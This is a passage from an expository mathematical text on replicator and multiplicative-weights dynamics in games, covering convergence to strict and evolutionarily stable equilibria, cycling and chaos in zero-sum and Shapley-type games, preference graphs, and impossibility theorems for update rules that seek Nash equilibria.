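At a strict equilibrium, any player who deviates alone does strictly worse. Such an equilibrium must be pure, because a player who mixes can move probability between the strategies in the mixture without lowering their payoff. This makes it easy to find in a payoff table, where it is a cell in which each player's strategy is the unique best reply to the others.

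Suppose that, at an equilibrium, each player's strategy earns at least 2δ more than any alternative. Payoffs are continuous, so the advantage is still at least δ in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium. There, the ratio of each alternative's probability to that of the equilibrium strategy falls at least as fast as e^(−δt). The probabilities of the equilibrium strategies also keep rising, so the run cannot leave the neighbourhood and converges exponentially to the equilibrium. Near the profile where both players choose Bach, the row player's probability of not choosing Bach shrinks roughly as e^(−3t) and the column player's as e^(−2t).

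This guarantee holds for every finite game with a strict equilibrium, but only from starting points near that equilibrium, and it doesn't establish how near they must be. In the stag hunt, everyone hunting stag is a strict equilibrium, yet the run from the uniform start converged to everyone hunting hare.

*Games played by Exponential Weights Algorithms* (2024) proves a related result for players who respond to the moves their opponents actually make, rather than to the opponents' probabilities. With probability one, either the players eventually play one strict equilibrium at every stage, or their mixed strategies approach the set of profiles that give every strict equilibrium probability zero. The players have a positive chance of playing any given strict equilibrium from the first stage onward, but the existence of a strict equilibrium does not guarantee that every run will reach one.

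### Evolutionarily stable strategies

A mixed equilibrium is never strict, so the last argument cannot apply to it. In a single population, evolutionary stability can take the place of strictness. A population state x̂ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other state x, a population at x̂ that admits a small enough share ε of invaders playing x does better than the invaders:

x̂·A[εx + (1 − ε)x̂] > x·A[εx + (1 − ε)x̂]

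van Strien (2024), in *Dynamics of Learning and Iterated Games*, shows that this is equivalent to a condition that is easier to use: x̂·Ax > x·Ax for every x near x̂ other than x̂ itself. In other words, x̂ earns more against any nearby population than that population earns against itself.

To turn this into a proof of convergence, one needs a measure of distance from x̂ that suits the replicator equation. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

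D(x) = Σᵢ x̂ᵢ log(x̂ᵢ/xᵢ)

where the sum covers the strategies that x̂ uses. It is zero at x̂, positive everywhere else, and infinite if x lacks a strategy that x̂ uses. Only the xᵢ change during a run, and the equation gives the rate of change of log xᵢ directly, so

dD/dt = −Σᵢ x̂ᵢ [(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax] = −(x̂·Ax − x·Ax)

The last bracket is positive near an evolutionarily stable state x̂, so the divergence falls to zero and every run that starts close enough to x̂ converges to it.

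If x̂ uses every pure strategy, the result becomes global. All strategies then earn the same against x̂, so x̂·Ax − x·Ax equals (x̂ − x)·A(x − x̂). Doubling the distance from x̂ in a given direction multiplies this expression by four, so its sign depends only on the direction. If it is positive everywhere near x̂ except at x̂ itself, it is positive everywhere else too, and every interior run converges to x̂. *Learning in Nonatomic Games, Part I* (Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) defines a globally evolutionarily stable state by the same inequality over the whole space and notes that a game has at most one.

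An evolutionarily stable state that leaves out some strategies may attract only part of the state space. In the stag hunt, for example, both pure states are evolutionarily stable, so neither attracts the whole space. Some games, including standard rock-paper-scissors, have no evolutionarily stable state.

Evolutionary stability is sufficient for nearby runs to converge, but not necessary. In one of van Strien's examples, the payoff matrix has rows (0, 6, −4), (−3, 0, 5) and (−1, 3, 0). Runs that start near the uniform mixture spiral into it, with deviations shrinking roughly as e^(−t/3). But the mixture is not evolutionarily stable, because the first pure strategy is a strict equilibrium, and an evolutionarily stable state that uses every strategy must be the only equilibrium.

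### Hawk-dove with one population and with two

Two animals contest a resource, and each acts as a hawk, which fights, or a dove, which gives way to a hawk.

| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Dove** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

In a single population with a share h of hawks, hawks earn 3(1 − h) and doves earn 2 − h. The difference is 1 − 2h, so

dh/dt = h(1 − h)(1 − 2h)

The half-and-half mixture of hawks and doves is evolutionarily stable. If h is the share of hawks, the mixture's divergence from the current population is −½ log[4h(1 − h)], which falls at the rate 2(h − ½)². This rate is positive for every h except 1/2, so every run that starts with both hawks and doves converges to the mixture. A run that starts at h = 0.9 reaches 0.72 after two units of time, 0.55 after five and 0.504 after ten.

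With one population per player, let x and y be the two players' probabilities of choosing hawk. Then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x)

If x and y start equal they stay equal, and the run repeats the single-population one. Otherwise, subtracting the players' log-odds gives

d/dt [log(x/(1 − x)) − log(y/(1 − y))] = 2(x − y)

Whichever player starts out more hawkish becomes steadily more hawkish relative to the other. This is a potential game with isolated rest points, so the run must converge, and the widening gap rules out the mixed equilibrium as the limit. The run therefore ends with one player playing hawk and the other playing dove. If the players' probabilities of playing hawk start at x = 0.9 and y = 0.8, both fall at first, because hawk earns less than dove. By the time y reaches 1/2, x has fallen to 0.83. After that, x rises toward one while y keeps falling toward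 zero.

The potential explains the difference. One possible potential is the probability that the players act differently, x(1 − y) + y(1 − x), which has a saddle point at the mixture x = y = 1/2. A single population stays on the line x = y, where the potential is highest at the mixture, so it climbs to that point. Two populations that differ at all move away from the mixture, because the potential is lowest there along the line x + y = 1.

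Van Strien shows that this is typical of games with two players and two strategies each. Apart from degenerate cases, an equilibrium in which both players mix is either a saddle or a centre, and runs near a centre circle it without approaching. This happens because a player's own mixture does not affect the difference between the payoffs of that player's strategies, so a deviation in the mixture does not directly correct itself. Evolutionary stability in one population is therefore no evidence that a search with one population per player will find the same mixture.

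As in Bach or Stravinsky, a run that starts with x and y almost equal will probably meet a regret threshold before it moves away from the saddle. Each player's expected payoff is 1.5 at the mixed equilibrium there, whereas at a pure equilibrium the hawk gets 3 and the dove gets 1.

### When the steps are too large

Of the arguments above, the one for dominated strategies holds up best when a computer runs the dynamics in discrete steps. Under the exponential update, the log-ratio of two strategies changes in each step by exactly α times the difference in their payoffs, so a strictly dominated strategy decays at any step size. Strict equilibria also still attract nearby runs. The arguments from potential and divergence are less robust because they show that a quantity improves at each instant, and a long step can overshoot the point where the improvement ends.

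In single-population hawk-dove, one step of either update multiplies a small deviation from the mixed equilibrium by about 1 − α/2. A theorem of Falniowski and Mertikopoulos implies that every interior run converges if α is at most 4. Above 4, the exponential update eventually alternates between two points on opposite sides of 1/2, from all but countably many starting points. The linear update also fails to converge from almost all starting points. It becomes chaotic as α approaches 8, and above 8 it can produce negative probabilities. The exponential update is not chaotic here only because the two strategies gain equally from being rare.

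The same thing happens in congestion games with two players. In the simplest example in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017), each player picks one of two identical roads, at a cost of 0.5 for driving alone and 1 for sharing. Both start with the same probability of taking the first road and use the exponential update with α = 10. If the first road is likely to be crowded, both move to the second, which then becomes crowded. Almost every such run settles into a cycle in which both players take the first road with probability 0.145 at one step and 0.855 at the next. Each player's regret is about 0.30 at both points, so no reasonable threshold would stop the run. When the roads cost 0.25 and 0.35 per user and α is 40, the update is chaotic.

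These proofs cover only players who start with identical strategies, but a program creates this situation in any symmetric game if it starts every player from the uniform distribution and updates them simultaneously. The step sizes, however, are extreme. In the first game, α would have to be at most 2 to keep α times the payoff range at or below 1, the safe limit for the linear update.

Palaiopanos and colleagues also find an update that cannot overshoot in this way. It multiplies each probability by (1 − εc)/(1 − εc̄), where c is the strategy's expected cost, c̄ is the player's average cost, and ε is any constant small enough to keep 1 − εc positive. With payoffs defined as 1/ε − c, this is the rule from the previous section that divides each payoff by the average. In every congestion game, with any number of players, the update lowers the expected potential (here a measure of cost) at each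 step until it reaches a rest point. If the rest points are isolated, interior runs converge to an equilibrium.

The proof uses Baum and Eagon's inequality, which applies to any polynomial in the players' probabilities with no negative coefficients. If we multiply each probability by the polynomial's partial derivative with respect to it, then rescale so that each player's probabilities sum to one, the polynomial's value increases unless the probabilities stay the same. Palaiopanos and colleagues construct such a polynomial, equal to a constant minus the expected potential, whose partial derivatives are 1/ε − c. One step of their update is therefore one step of Baum and Eagon's procedure.

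Another remedy is to update one player at a time. If the other players' strategies stay fixed, the exponential update raises that player's expected payoff for any α, and so does the linear update as long as no probability becomes negative. In a potential game, W then rises by the same amount. The two drivers can no longer undo each other's improvement, though the order in which they update may determine which driver gets which road.

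## Games in which the dynamics do not settle

In the congestion games above, runs failed to converge only because their steps were too large. In other games, even the exact solution of the replicator equation never settles, so smaller steps would not make the runs converge.

### Matching pennies

Two players each choose heads or tails. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. If x and y are the players' probabilities of heads, the row player expects (2x − 1)(2y − 1) and the column player expects the negative of that. The only equilibrium is x = y = 1/2. The replicator equations are

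dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

The row player shifts toward whichever side the column player favours, and the column player shifts away from whichever side the row player favours. To see that this chase never ends, consider the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y). Its logarithm changes at the rate

−2(2x − 1)(2y − 1) + 2(2x − 1)(2y − 1) = 0

so the product is constant. It equals 1/16 at the equilibrium and zero on the boundary, and the profiles that share any value in between form a closed loop around the equilibrium. Every interior run circles on its own loop for ever, unless it starts exactly at the equilibrium.

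Total regret also cycles. The row player's better option earns |2y − 1| and the column player's earns |2x − 1|, while their actual payoffs sum to zero, so total regret is |2x − 1| + |2y − 1|. A run from (0.7, 0.5) starts with a total regret of 0.4, which rises to about 0.578 when x and y are equally far from 1/2, then returns to 0.4 when x reaches 1/2. This pattern repeats four times per loop, and a loop takes about 6.6 units of time, or 66 steps with α = 0.1. The run would therefore never stop with a threshold below 0.4, and would stop before its first step with any other threshold.

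The total regret of a run from (0.51, 0.5) stays between 0.02 and 0.028 only because the run starts near the equilibrium. The uniform start is the equilibrium itself, so its regret is zero.

### Recurrence in zero-sum games

Something similar happens in every two-player zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium σ*. The conserved quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the previous section, summed over the two players. Call it D. In matching pennies it equals −½ log[16x(1 − x)y(1 − y)]. In general,

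dD/dt = −Σᵢ [uᵢ(σ*ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)]

The terms uᵢ(σ) sum to zero because the game is zero-sum. The other two terms also cancel. Since σ* uses every strategy, each player is indifferent among all their strategies when the opponent plays σ*. The row player's equilibrium strategy therefore earns v against any opposing strategy, and the column player's earns −v.

When D is constant, regret is also limited. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) gives an inequality under which total regret is at most 2a√D, where a is the largest payoff in absolute value. For the loop through (0.7, 0.5), this implies a ceiling of 0.59, just above the true maximum of 0.578.

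A constant D confines a run to a curve when each player has two strategies, but allows more complicated motion when they have more. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, proved that almost every run is still recurrent, meaning that it returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Their proof uses the logarithms of the ratios between a player's probabilities. Each log-ratio changes at a rate that depends only on what the other players do, so a block of starting points drawn in these coordinates can change shape over time but keeps the same volume. Because D is constant, every probability stays away from zero and the log-ratios stay bounded. Recurrence then follows from a theorem that Henri Poincaré published in 1890, by which a block of fixed volume that moves forever within a bounded region must keep overlapping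 its earlier positions. The theorem puts no limit on how long a return may take.

The result also covers games that become zero-sum after rescaling each player's payoffs, and networks in which each player faces several zero-sum opponents. If a two-player zero-sum game has no fully mixed equilibrium, the strategies that no equilibrium uses die out, and the run approaches the smaller game formed by the remaining strategies. If the only equilibrium is pure, only one profile remains and the run converges to it. Otherwise the run generally keeps circulating among the remaining strategies.

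A symmetric start can hide non-convergence. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) adds a fourth strategy, "Fork", which loses 10 to each of the other three, to single-population rock-paper-scissors. From the uniform start, Fork dies out and the run converges to the equilibrium where rock, paper and scissors each have a one-third share. From (3/16, 5/16, 1/4, 1/4), Fork also dies out, but the run approaches a loop around that equilibrium.

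### Why computed runs spiral outward

A program that takes discrete steps doesn't even stay on its loop. Write gᵢ(s) for the amount by which strategy s earns more than player i's average. A simultaneous linear update multiplies σᵢ(s) by 1 + αgᵢ(s), so D changes by

−Σᵢ Σₛ σ*ᵢ(s) log(1 + αgᵢ(s)) ≥ −α Σᵢ Σₛ σ*ᵢ(s) gᵢ(s) = 0

The inequality holds because log(1 + z) is at most z. The last sum is zero, as it was in the continuous-time calculation of dD/dt. Since log(1 + z) equals z only at z = 0, the divergence strictly increases at every step from an interior profile that is not an equilibrium.

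Near the centre of matching pennies, each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, the distance grows by only 0.5% per step, but by about 37% per loop. The run from (0.7, 0.5) returns to y = 1/2 after about 67 steps, with x near 0.77. Its total regret is lowest at the start, at 0.4, and never falls below about 0.53 after those 67 steps. Dividing α by ten makes the drift ten times slower per unit of time and a hundred times slower per step, but the distance still grows.

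The exponential update drifts outward too. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves a lower bound on the growth of the divergence whenever a zero-sum game has a fully mixed equilibrium. *Hedging in games* (2020) proves that in matching pennies the divergence reaches 20 within a number of steps proportional to 1/α². By then, at least one player's probability of playing heads or tails is below one in a billion.

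Boone and Piliouras point to leapfrog schemes, which physicists use to simulate systems with conserved energy, as a remedy for the drift. These schemes restore recurrence in zero-sum games, so a run stays near its loop. This matches the behavior of the differential equation but brings the run no closer to an equilibrium.

### Rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes

Rock-paper-scissors shows how a small change in payoffs can decide between convergence, loops and outward spirals. Suppose that a single population plays it, with a payoff of b for a win, −a for a loss and 0 for a tie, where a and b are positive. Equal thirds are an equilibrium for all such values. If P is the product of the three shares, adding up the logarithmic form of the replicator equation for the three strategies gives

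d/dt log P = (b − a)[1 − 3(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁)]

The term in square brackets equals half the sum of the squared differences between the shares, so it is zero at the centre and positive everywhere else. If b > a, P rises to its maximum of 1/27 and every interior run converges to equal thirds. If b = a, P is constant and the runs are closed loops. If b < a, P falls toward zero and every interior run away from the centre spirals out to the boundary.

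With a = 2 and b = 1, a small deviation from the centre grows as e^(t/6) while it rotates, so it more than triples with each full rotation. Once the run nears the boundary, it visits the corners in order. While nearly everyone plays rock, the share playing paper, which beats rock, grows as e^(bt), and the share playing scissors shrinks as e^(−at). When paper takes over, scissors must grow next, but it is now much rarer than paper was when the run reached the rock corner. Each stay therefore lasts about a/b times as long as the one before, or twice as long in this example.

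Such a run can look converged because the shares barely move for long stretches, but a player near a corner has a regret of about 1, and between corners that regret never drops below about 0.44. The rare shares also become extremely small. If the next strategy to take over has a share of 10⁻³ on arrival at one corner, the corresponding share seven corners later is roughly 10⁻³⁸⁴, which a double-precision program rounds to zero. The run then gets stuck at a pure profile that is not an equilibrium.

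Step size matters most when b is only slightly larger than a. With a = 1 and b = 1.1, the differential equation converges so slowly that the outward drift of the linear update can outweigh the convergence. This happens when the step size α exceeds about 0.09. A run that starts near the centre converges at α = 0.05 but spirals away at α = 0.1.

The Nash equilibrium is the same in all these games, so equilibrium analysis alone gives no reason to expect different play. *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* tested this with groups of twelve people who played 100 rounds. The groups strayed far from equal thirds more often when the payoff for a win was low than when it was higher, as the replicator equation would suggest.

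### Mixed equilibria with one population per player

When b > a, the dynamics converge in a single population, but as in hawk-dove, this convergence doesn't carry over to one population per player. With a = 1 and b = 2, two players who start with the same mixture still converge to equal thirds. If their starting mixtures differ slightly, their shared deviation from equal thirds shrinks as e^(−t/6), while the difference between their mixtures grows as e^(t/6).

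The two rates cancel because volume in log-ratio coordinates is constant. This part of the recurrence proof requires only that a player's payoffs from their own pure strategies do not depend on their own mixture, which is true in every game with one population per player, whether or not it is zero-sum. If a fully mixed equilibrium attracted all nearby runs, a small block of starting points around it would shrink to a point, and its volume would fall to zero. Because volume is constant, no fully mixed equilibrium can be an attractor in these games. In a single population, however, a strategy's payoff depends on its own share. Boone and Piliouras show that volume is then constant only in games equivalent to zero-sum ones, so convergence is possible in rock-paper-scissors with b > a.

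The argument also applies to equilibria in which players mix over only some of their strategies, because a run that starts with only those strategies stays within the smaller game they form. A pure equilibrium that is not strict also fails to attract all nearby runs, because some player has two equally good strategies and every mixture of the two is another rest point. So with one population per player, only strict equilibria attract every run that starts close enough. Some runs may still converge to other equilibria, but a slight change to the starting point can send them elsewhere.

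### Shapley's game

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley constructed a game to show that fictitious play, in which each player best responds to the opponent's past choices, need not lead to equilibrium. In one version, each player chooses A, B or C. The row player wants to match the column player, and the column player wants to be one letter ahead of the row player, with A following C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
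| **A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **B** | −1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **C** | 0, 1 | −1, −1 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose A, B and C with equal probability, and each has an expected payoff of 0. Under the replicator equation, a typical small deviation from this equilibrium grows as e^(t/2). Runs that start near the equilibrium approach a cycle of six pure profiles on the boundary, rather than ending up on a loop around the equilibrium as they do in matching pennies. The cycle goes from (A, A) to (A, B), (B, B), (B, C), (C, C), (C, A) and back to (A, A). At each profile, one player gets 1 and the other can get 1 by switching actions.

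As in rock-paper-scissors with a > b, the run stays longer at each profile than at the previous one, here about 2.5 times as long. Total regret is close to 1 during each stay and falls only to 1/3 during a switch. The players' payoffs always sum to 1 on this cycle, compared with 0 at the equilibrium, so failing to find the equilibrium can be good for the players.

In 1993, James Jordan found a similar game with three players and two strategies each, in which runs also approach a cycle of six pure profiles. Robert Kleinberg and colleagues later showed that the players' payoffs on such a cycle can exceed their equilibrium payoffs by any amount.

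### Chaos

Some runs that fail to converge are chaotic rather than cyclic. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) studied two players learning a generalized rock-paper-scissors game. In the zero-sum case, they found Hamiltonian chaos, the kind that occurs in physical systems with conserved energy. Some starting points lead to simple motion, while others lead to irregular motion in which nearly identical starts soon lead to different profiles. When the game was not zero-sum, they found chaotic transients, which are long irregular stretches that eventually give way to other behavior.

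Matching pennies cannot be chaotic because it has only two changing quantities, x and y, and the constant divergence restricts the motion to a curve. When two players have three strategies each, there are four independent probabilities in total, and one conserved quantity still leaves three dimensions, which is enough for chaos. This chaos comes from the differential equation, unlike the chaos that long steps caused in congestion games, so dividing α by ten does not remove it. The chaos makes the later part of a computed run depend on rounding errors, so two programs that run the same game from the same start can report different final profiles.

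Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, applied an adaptive learning rule to games with random payoffs and found single and multiple fixed points, limit cycles and chaos. For games with many strategies, they calculated that the range of parameters in which learning converges to a stable fixed point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. Their rule is related to replicator dynamics but not identical, so this is indirect evidence about how often a replicator search will fail to converge.

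### Checking the preference graph before a run

One can often predict non-convergence from the payoff table. *Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) surveys a tool for this, the preference graph, which has one node for each pure profile. An arrow joins any two profiles that differ in a single player's strategy and points to the profile that player prefers. A sink component is a set of profiles in which one can follow arrows from any profile to any other, and no arrow leads out of the set. Every finite game has at least one sink component, and standard algorithms find them all in time roughly proportional to the size of the graph.

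In a game without ties, a sink component with one profile is a strict equilibrium. Bach or Stravinsky has two such equilibria. In matching pennies, the arrows form a single cycle through all four profiles, so the whole game is one sink component. In Shapley's game, the only sink component is a cycle of six profiles, and the arrows from the other three profiles lead into it.

These components matter because every attractor of the replicator dynamics contains at least one of them, as Biggar and Shames proved in 2023. Part of the reason is that when all players but one stick to pure strategies and the remaining player mixes two, the run moves along the edge between two pure profiles in the direction of the arrow. An attractor that contains one pure profile must therefore contain every profile that the arrows lead to from there. Every attractor does contain a pure profile, because volume conservation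 prevents it from lying wholly in the interior of the game, or of any smaller game on its boundary.

A game therefore has at most as many attractors as sink components. If no sink component is a single profile, the game has no strict equilibrium, and the dynamics may not converge. *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) shows that if a game has no ties and the arrows lead from every profile to some pure equilibrium, then the smallest attractors are exactly the strict equilibria. It also reports that nearly all random games with at least one pure equilibrium have this property when there are many players and relatively few strategies each. This is more encouraging than the result of Sanders and colleagues, but they studied games that have many strategies and need not have a pure equilibrium.

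Researchers had hoped for an exact correspondence, with one attractor for each sink component. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, refuted this. The core of one counterexample is a game in which three players choose 0 or 1, and each gets 1 if the sum of their choices is odd and 0 if it is even. Any player gains by leaving (0, 0, 0), but the arrows from there lead only to profiles with a single 1, where they stop. None leads to (1, 1, 1). Now let all three players choose 1 with the same probability w. The replicator equation becomes

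dw/dt = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)²

which is never negative. From any w between 0 and 1/2, a run approaches 1/2, and from just above 1/2 it continues to (1, 1, 1). An attractor that contains (0, 0, 0) must therefore contain (1, 1, 1) as well. Biggar and Papadimitriou embed this game in a larger one where the two profiles belong to different sink components, so a single attractor contains both. The arrows miss this route because they allow only one player to change at a time, whereas in the dynamics all three shift together. A more elaborate example shows that the correspondence also fails with two players.

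Payoff sizes can therefore matter as well as preferences. Abbadi and colleagues show four games with the same preference graph that differ in a single payoff, yet whose runs end up in different parts of the strategy space. They also give a test that uses the sizes. For a profile β inside a set and a profile α outside it, add up what each player would gain at β by switching alone to their strategy in α:

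Φ(β, α) = Σᵢ [uᵢ(αᵢ, β₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(β)]

If this sum is not positive for any such pair, and no arrow leaves the set, then the region of all mixtures supported on the set is an attractor. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the version of Shapley's game above, let β = (A, A) and α = (C, B). The row player would lose 1 by switching to C and the column player would gain 1 by switching to B, so the sum is zero. The other pairs also give zero or less, which confirms that the six-profile cycle is an attractor.

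*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) proves that whenever a sink component is a simple cycle, the edges of that cycle form an attractor, regardless of the payoff sizes. This covers every version of Shapley's and Jordan's games, whereas earlier proofs for Jordan's game required special payoffs.

A cycle can also capture an open set of interior runs when some arrows lead out of it. Biggar and Papadimitriou give an eigenvalue test for this case. Far along such a run, each player's accumulated payoffs differ so much that the player almost always uses the leading strategy. During a stay at one profile, these payoffs grow at constant rates until another strategy catches up. A matrix describes the change during each stay, and the product of these matrices describes the change over a full lap. The cycle is stable if the product's largest eigenvalue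 is a single real number greater than 1 and its eigenvector corresponds to a positive stay at every profile. Each lap, the stays lengthen by a factor equal to that eigenvalue. For the version of Shapley's game above, the factor is about 270, the product of six factors of about 2.5. A cycle of four profiles, as in matching pennies, has a factor of exactly 1, so runs there keep to their own loops instead of converging to a common cycle.

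The graph can also make a game look harder than it is. In one two-player example from the 2025 paper, a column is strictly dominated, so its probability goes to zero in every interior run and play approaches a smaller game. Yet the arrows connect all the profiles, and the only attractor is the entire strategy space. Deleting strictly dominated strategies before drawing the graph is therefore worthwhile. Large games are also difficult to graph, since a game with twenty players and three strategies each has about 3.5 billion pure profiles.

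## Whether another update rule could always reach equilibrium

Other update rules do better than replicator dynamics in some games. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) notes that several newer rules, including optimistic mirror descent, provably converge in zero-sum games. Whether some rule could converge in every game depends on what information it may use, what counts as convergence, and how much computation each step may take.

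### Rules that ignore the other players' payoffs

An update rule is uncoupled if each player's motion depends only on the current profile and that player's own payoff function. Replicator dynamics are uncoupled, because the equation for player i contains uᵢ and no other player's payoffs. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no smooth uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game.

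Their theorem covers differential equations in which the rates of change depend smoothly on the current profile, without memory or randomness. They consider only games with a single equilibrium, which should be the easiest case. Convergence means that this equilibrium is a rest point, every run approaches it, and small deviations from it die out exponentially.

The proof uses Jordan's three-player game, whose cycle the previous section mentioned. The players sit in a circle and each has two strategies. A player earns 1 for choosing differently from the next player and 0 for choosing the same. If player i chooses the first strategy with probability xᵢ, the only equilibrium is (x₁, x₂, x₃) = (1/2, 1/2, 1/2).

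If player 3's payoff for choosing the first strategy when player 1 chooses the second changes slightly, from 1 to a, player 3 is indifferent when a(1 − x₁) = x₁. Setting a = y/(1 − y) moves the equilibrium to (y, 1/2, 1/2), for any y near 1/2. A convergent rule must leave that profile unchanged in the new game. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave player 1's strategy unchanged at (y, 1/2, 1/2) in the original game.

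Player 1's rate of change is therefore zero all along this line, so its derivative with respect to x₁ is zero at the equilibrium. The same argument applies to the other two players, so every diagonal entry in the matrix of derivatives at the equilibrium is zero. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is zero. Their real parts, which are the growth rates of small deviations, therefore also sum to zero and cannot all be negative, so the rule does not converge in the required sense.

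In Jordan's game, the replicator equation gives dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − x₁)(1 − 2x₂). The eigenvalues at equilibrium are −1/2 and 1/4 ± 0.43i, so a typical small deviation grows as e^(t/4). The previous section derived a similar obstacle from the conservation of volume, which is specific to the replicator equation, but Hart and Mas-Colell assume only that the players do not know each other's payoffs. They do not assume that the players try to earn more.

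Restricting the rule to games very similar to Jordan's would not guarantee convergence, because the proof changes the payoffs by arbitrarily small amounts. But Hart and Mas-Colell point out that uncoupled rules can converge when restricted to two-player zero-sum games, two-player potential games or dominance-solvable games. In a zero-sum game, for instance, a player's own payoffs determine the opponent's.

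A program that searches for equilibria has the whole payoff table, so it doesn't have to use an uncoupled rule. But the theorem rules out repairing the replicator equation by keeping its general form and finding a better function of each player's own payoffs.

### Adding memory and randomness

Uncoupled rules can do more if players experiment at random and remember some past play. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell) shows that remembering the last two periods is enough to reach a pure equilibrium with probability one in every game that has such an equilibrium.

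One period of memory is enough for most games with many players, though not for every game. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule in which each player, in each period, randomly either switches to a best reply or repeats their last choice. The rule reaches a pure equilibrium in any game where a chain of single-player best replies leads to one from every pure profile. Nearly all games with a pure equilibrium, no ties, many players and few strategies per player have this property, as is true of the similar property of preference graphs in the previous section. Exceptions become exponentially rarer as the number of players grows. Potential games, by contrast, become extremely rare among these games.

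This result limits the practical importance of the impossibility theorem, but it does not cover games whose only equilibria are mixed. It also gives no bound on how long the players take to reach equilibrium. If the number of players is fixed while the number of strategies grows, the fraction of games with a slightly stronger version of the property stays below one.

### A game whose equilibria form a loop

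Milionis and colleagues allow an update rule to use every player's payoffs. They require only that it be continuous, deterministic and memoryless, so the current strategy profile determines all later ones. Their impossibility theorem depends on a strict definition of convergence.

Milionis and colleagues count a rule as convergent in a game if its chain recurrent profiles are exactly the game's equilibria. A profile is chain recurrent if, however small the jumps must be, one can return to it by following the rule for long stretches and making a jump after each one. The jumps are like rounding errors chosen by an adversary to make the run cycle. Under replicator dynamics in matching pennies, every interior profile lies on a closed loop and is therefore chain recurrent, although only one is an equilibrium.

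They prove that no rule meets this condition in the following game, which Kohlberg and Mertens introduced in 1986.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game has six pure equilibria: (Top, Left), (Top, Right), (Middle, Right), (Middle, Centre), (Bottom, Centre) and (Bottom, Left). Moving from each to the next, and from the last back to the first, changes only one player's strategy, and every mixture along the way is also an equilibrium. The equilibria therefore form a six-sided loop in the four-dimensional space of strategy profiles.

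Suppose that a rule did converge in this sense. After some long time T, it would have carried every profile into a thin ring-shaped tube around the loop. The space of profiles has no holes, so the loop can shrink continuously to a point within it. Because the rule is continuous, applying it for time T to every stage of this shrinking gives another continuous shrinking, which stays inside the tube. This second shrinking starts with a curve that goes once around the tube, since the rule can only slide equilibria along the loop. But such a curve cannot shrink to a point without leaving the tube, so no such rule exists. Milionis and colleagues compare the space with the loop using the Conley index, an algebraic tool that detects holes.

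So in this game, any continuous update rule must make some runs cycle, make some runs end at a point that isn't an equilibrium, or move players away from some equilibria.

The game is degenerate, which for two players means that some mixed strategy has more pure best replies than strategies in its support. For example, all three columns are best replies to the single strategy Middle. Almost every game is nondegenerate, and a small change in the payoffs removes the obstacle for exact equilibria. Milionis and colleagues show that the obstacle persists for approximate equilibria if the chain recurrent profiles must be exactly the ε-equilibria. The ε-equilibria of their game form a thickened loop, and its hole remains open until ε is at least 0.09, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. Small changes to the payoffs do not close the hole, so the result holds for a set of games with positive measure.

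A search that stops on a regret threshold only needs to reach one ε-equilibrium. It does not matter whether the rule would later have moved away or whether other ε-equilibria are recurrent, so the theorem does not rule out a method that meets the threshold in every game.

### Heading straight for an equilibrium

A rule that picks one equilibrium and moves straight toward it converges in every nondegenerate game, even by the strict definition. Milionis and colleagues set the speed proportional to total regret so that the rule also leaves the other equilibria unchanged. In Bach or Stravinsky, the rule could move every profile toward the equilibrium where both players choose Bach. A run would stop early only if it reached one of the other two equilibria.

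*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) shows that the impossibility theorem depends on how convergence is defined. If every run only has to approach some equilibrium, the straight-line rule works in degenerate games too. It still works if there must also be a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every run until the run reaches an equilibrium, because distance from the chosen equilibrium is such a quantity. The theorem applies only if the Lyapunov function must also have the same value at all equilibria that are connected to each other, as those on the loop are.

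The straight-line rule is useless as a search method because one must find an equilibrium before taking the first step. Biggar and colleagues prove that no shortcut avoids this difficulty if P ≠ PPAD. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which is time bounded by a fixed power of the input size. PPAD is the class of problems that can be translated into a puzzle often called End-of-the-Line. The puzzle involves a huge directed graph made up of separate paths and cycles, with two small circuits that compute the node before and the node after any given node. The task is to find another end of a path, given one end. Another end must exist, but walking along the path to it may take exponentially many steps. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial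 time. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, and so that P ≠ PPAD.

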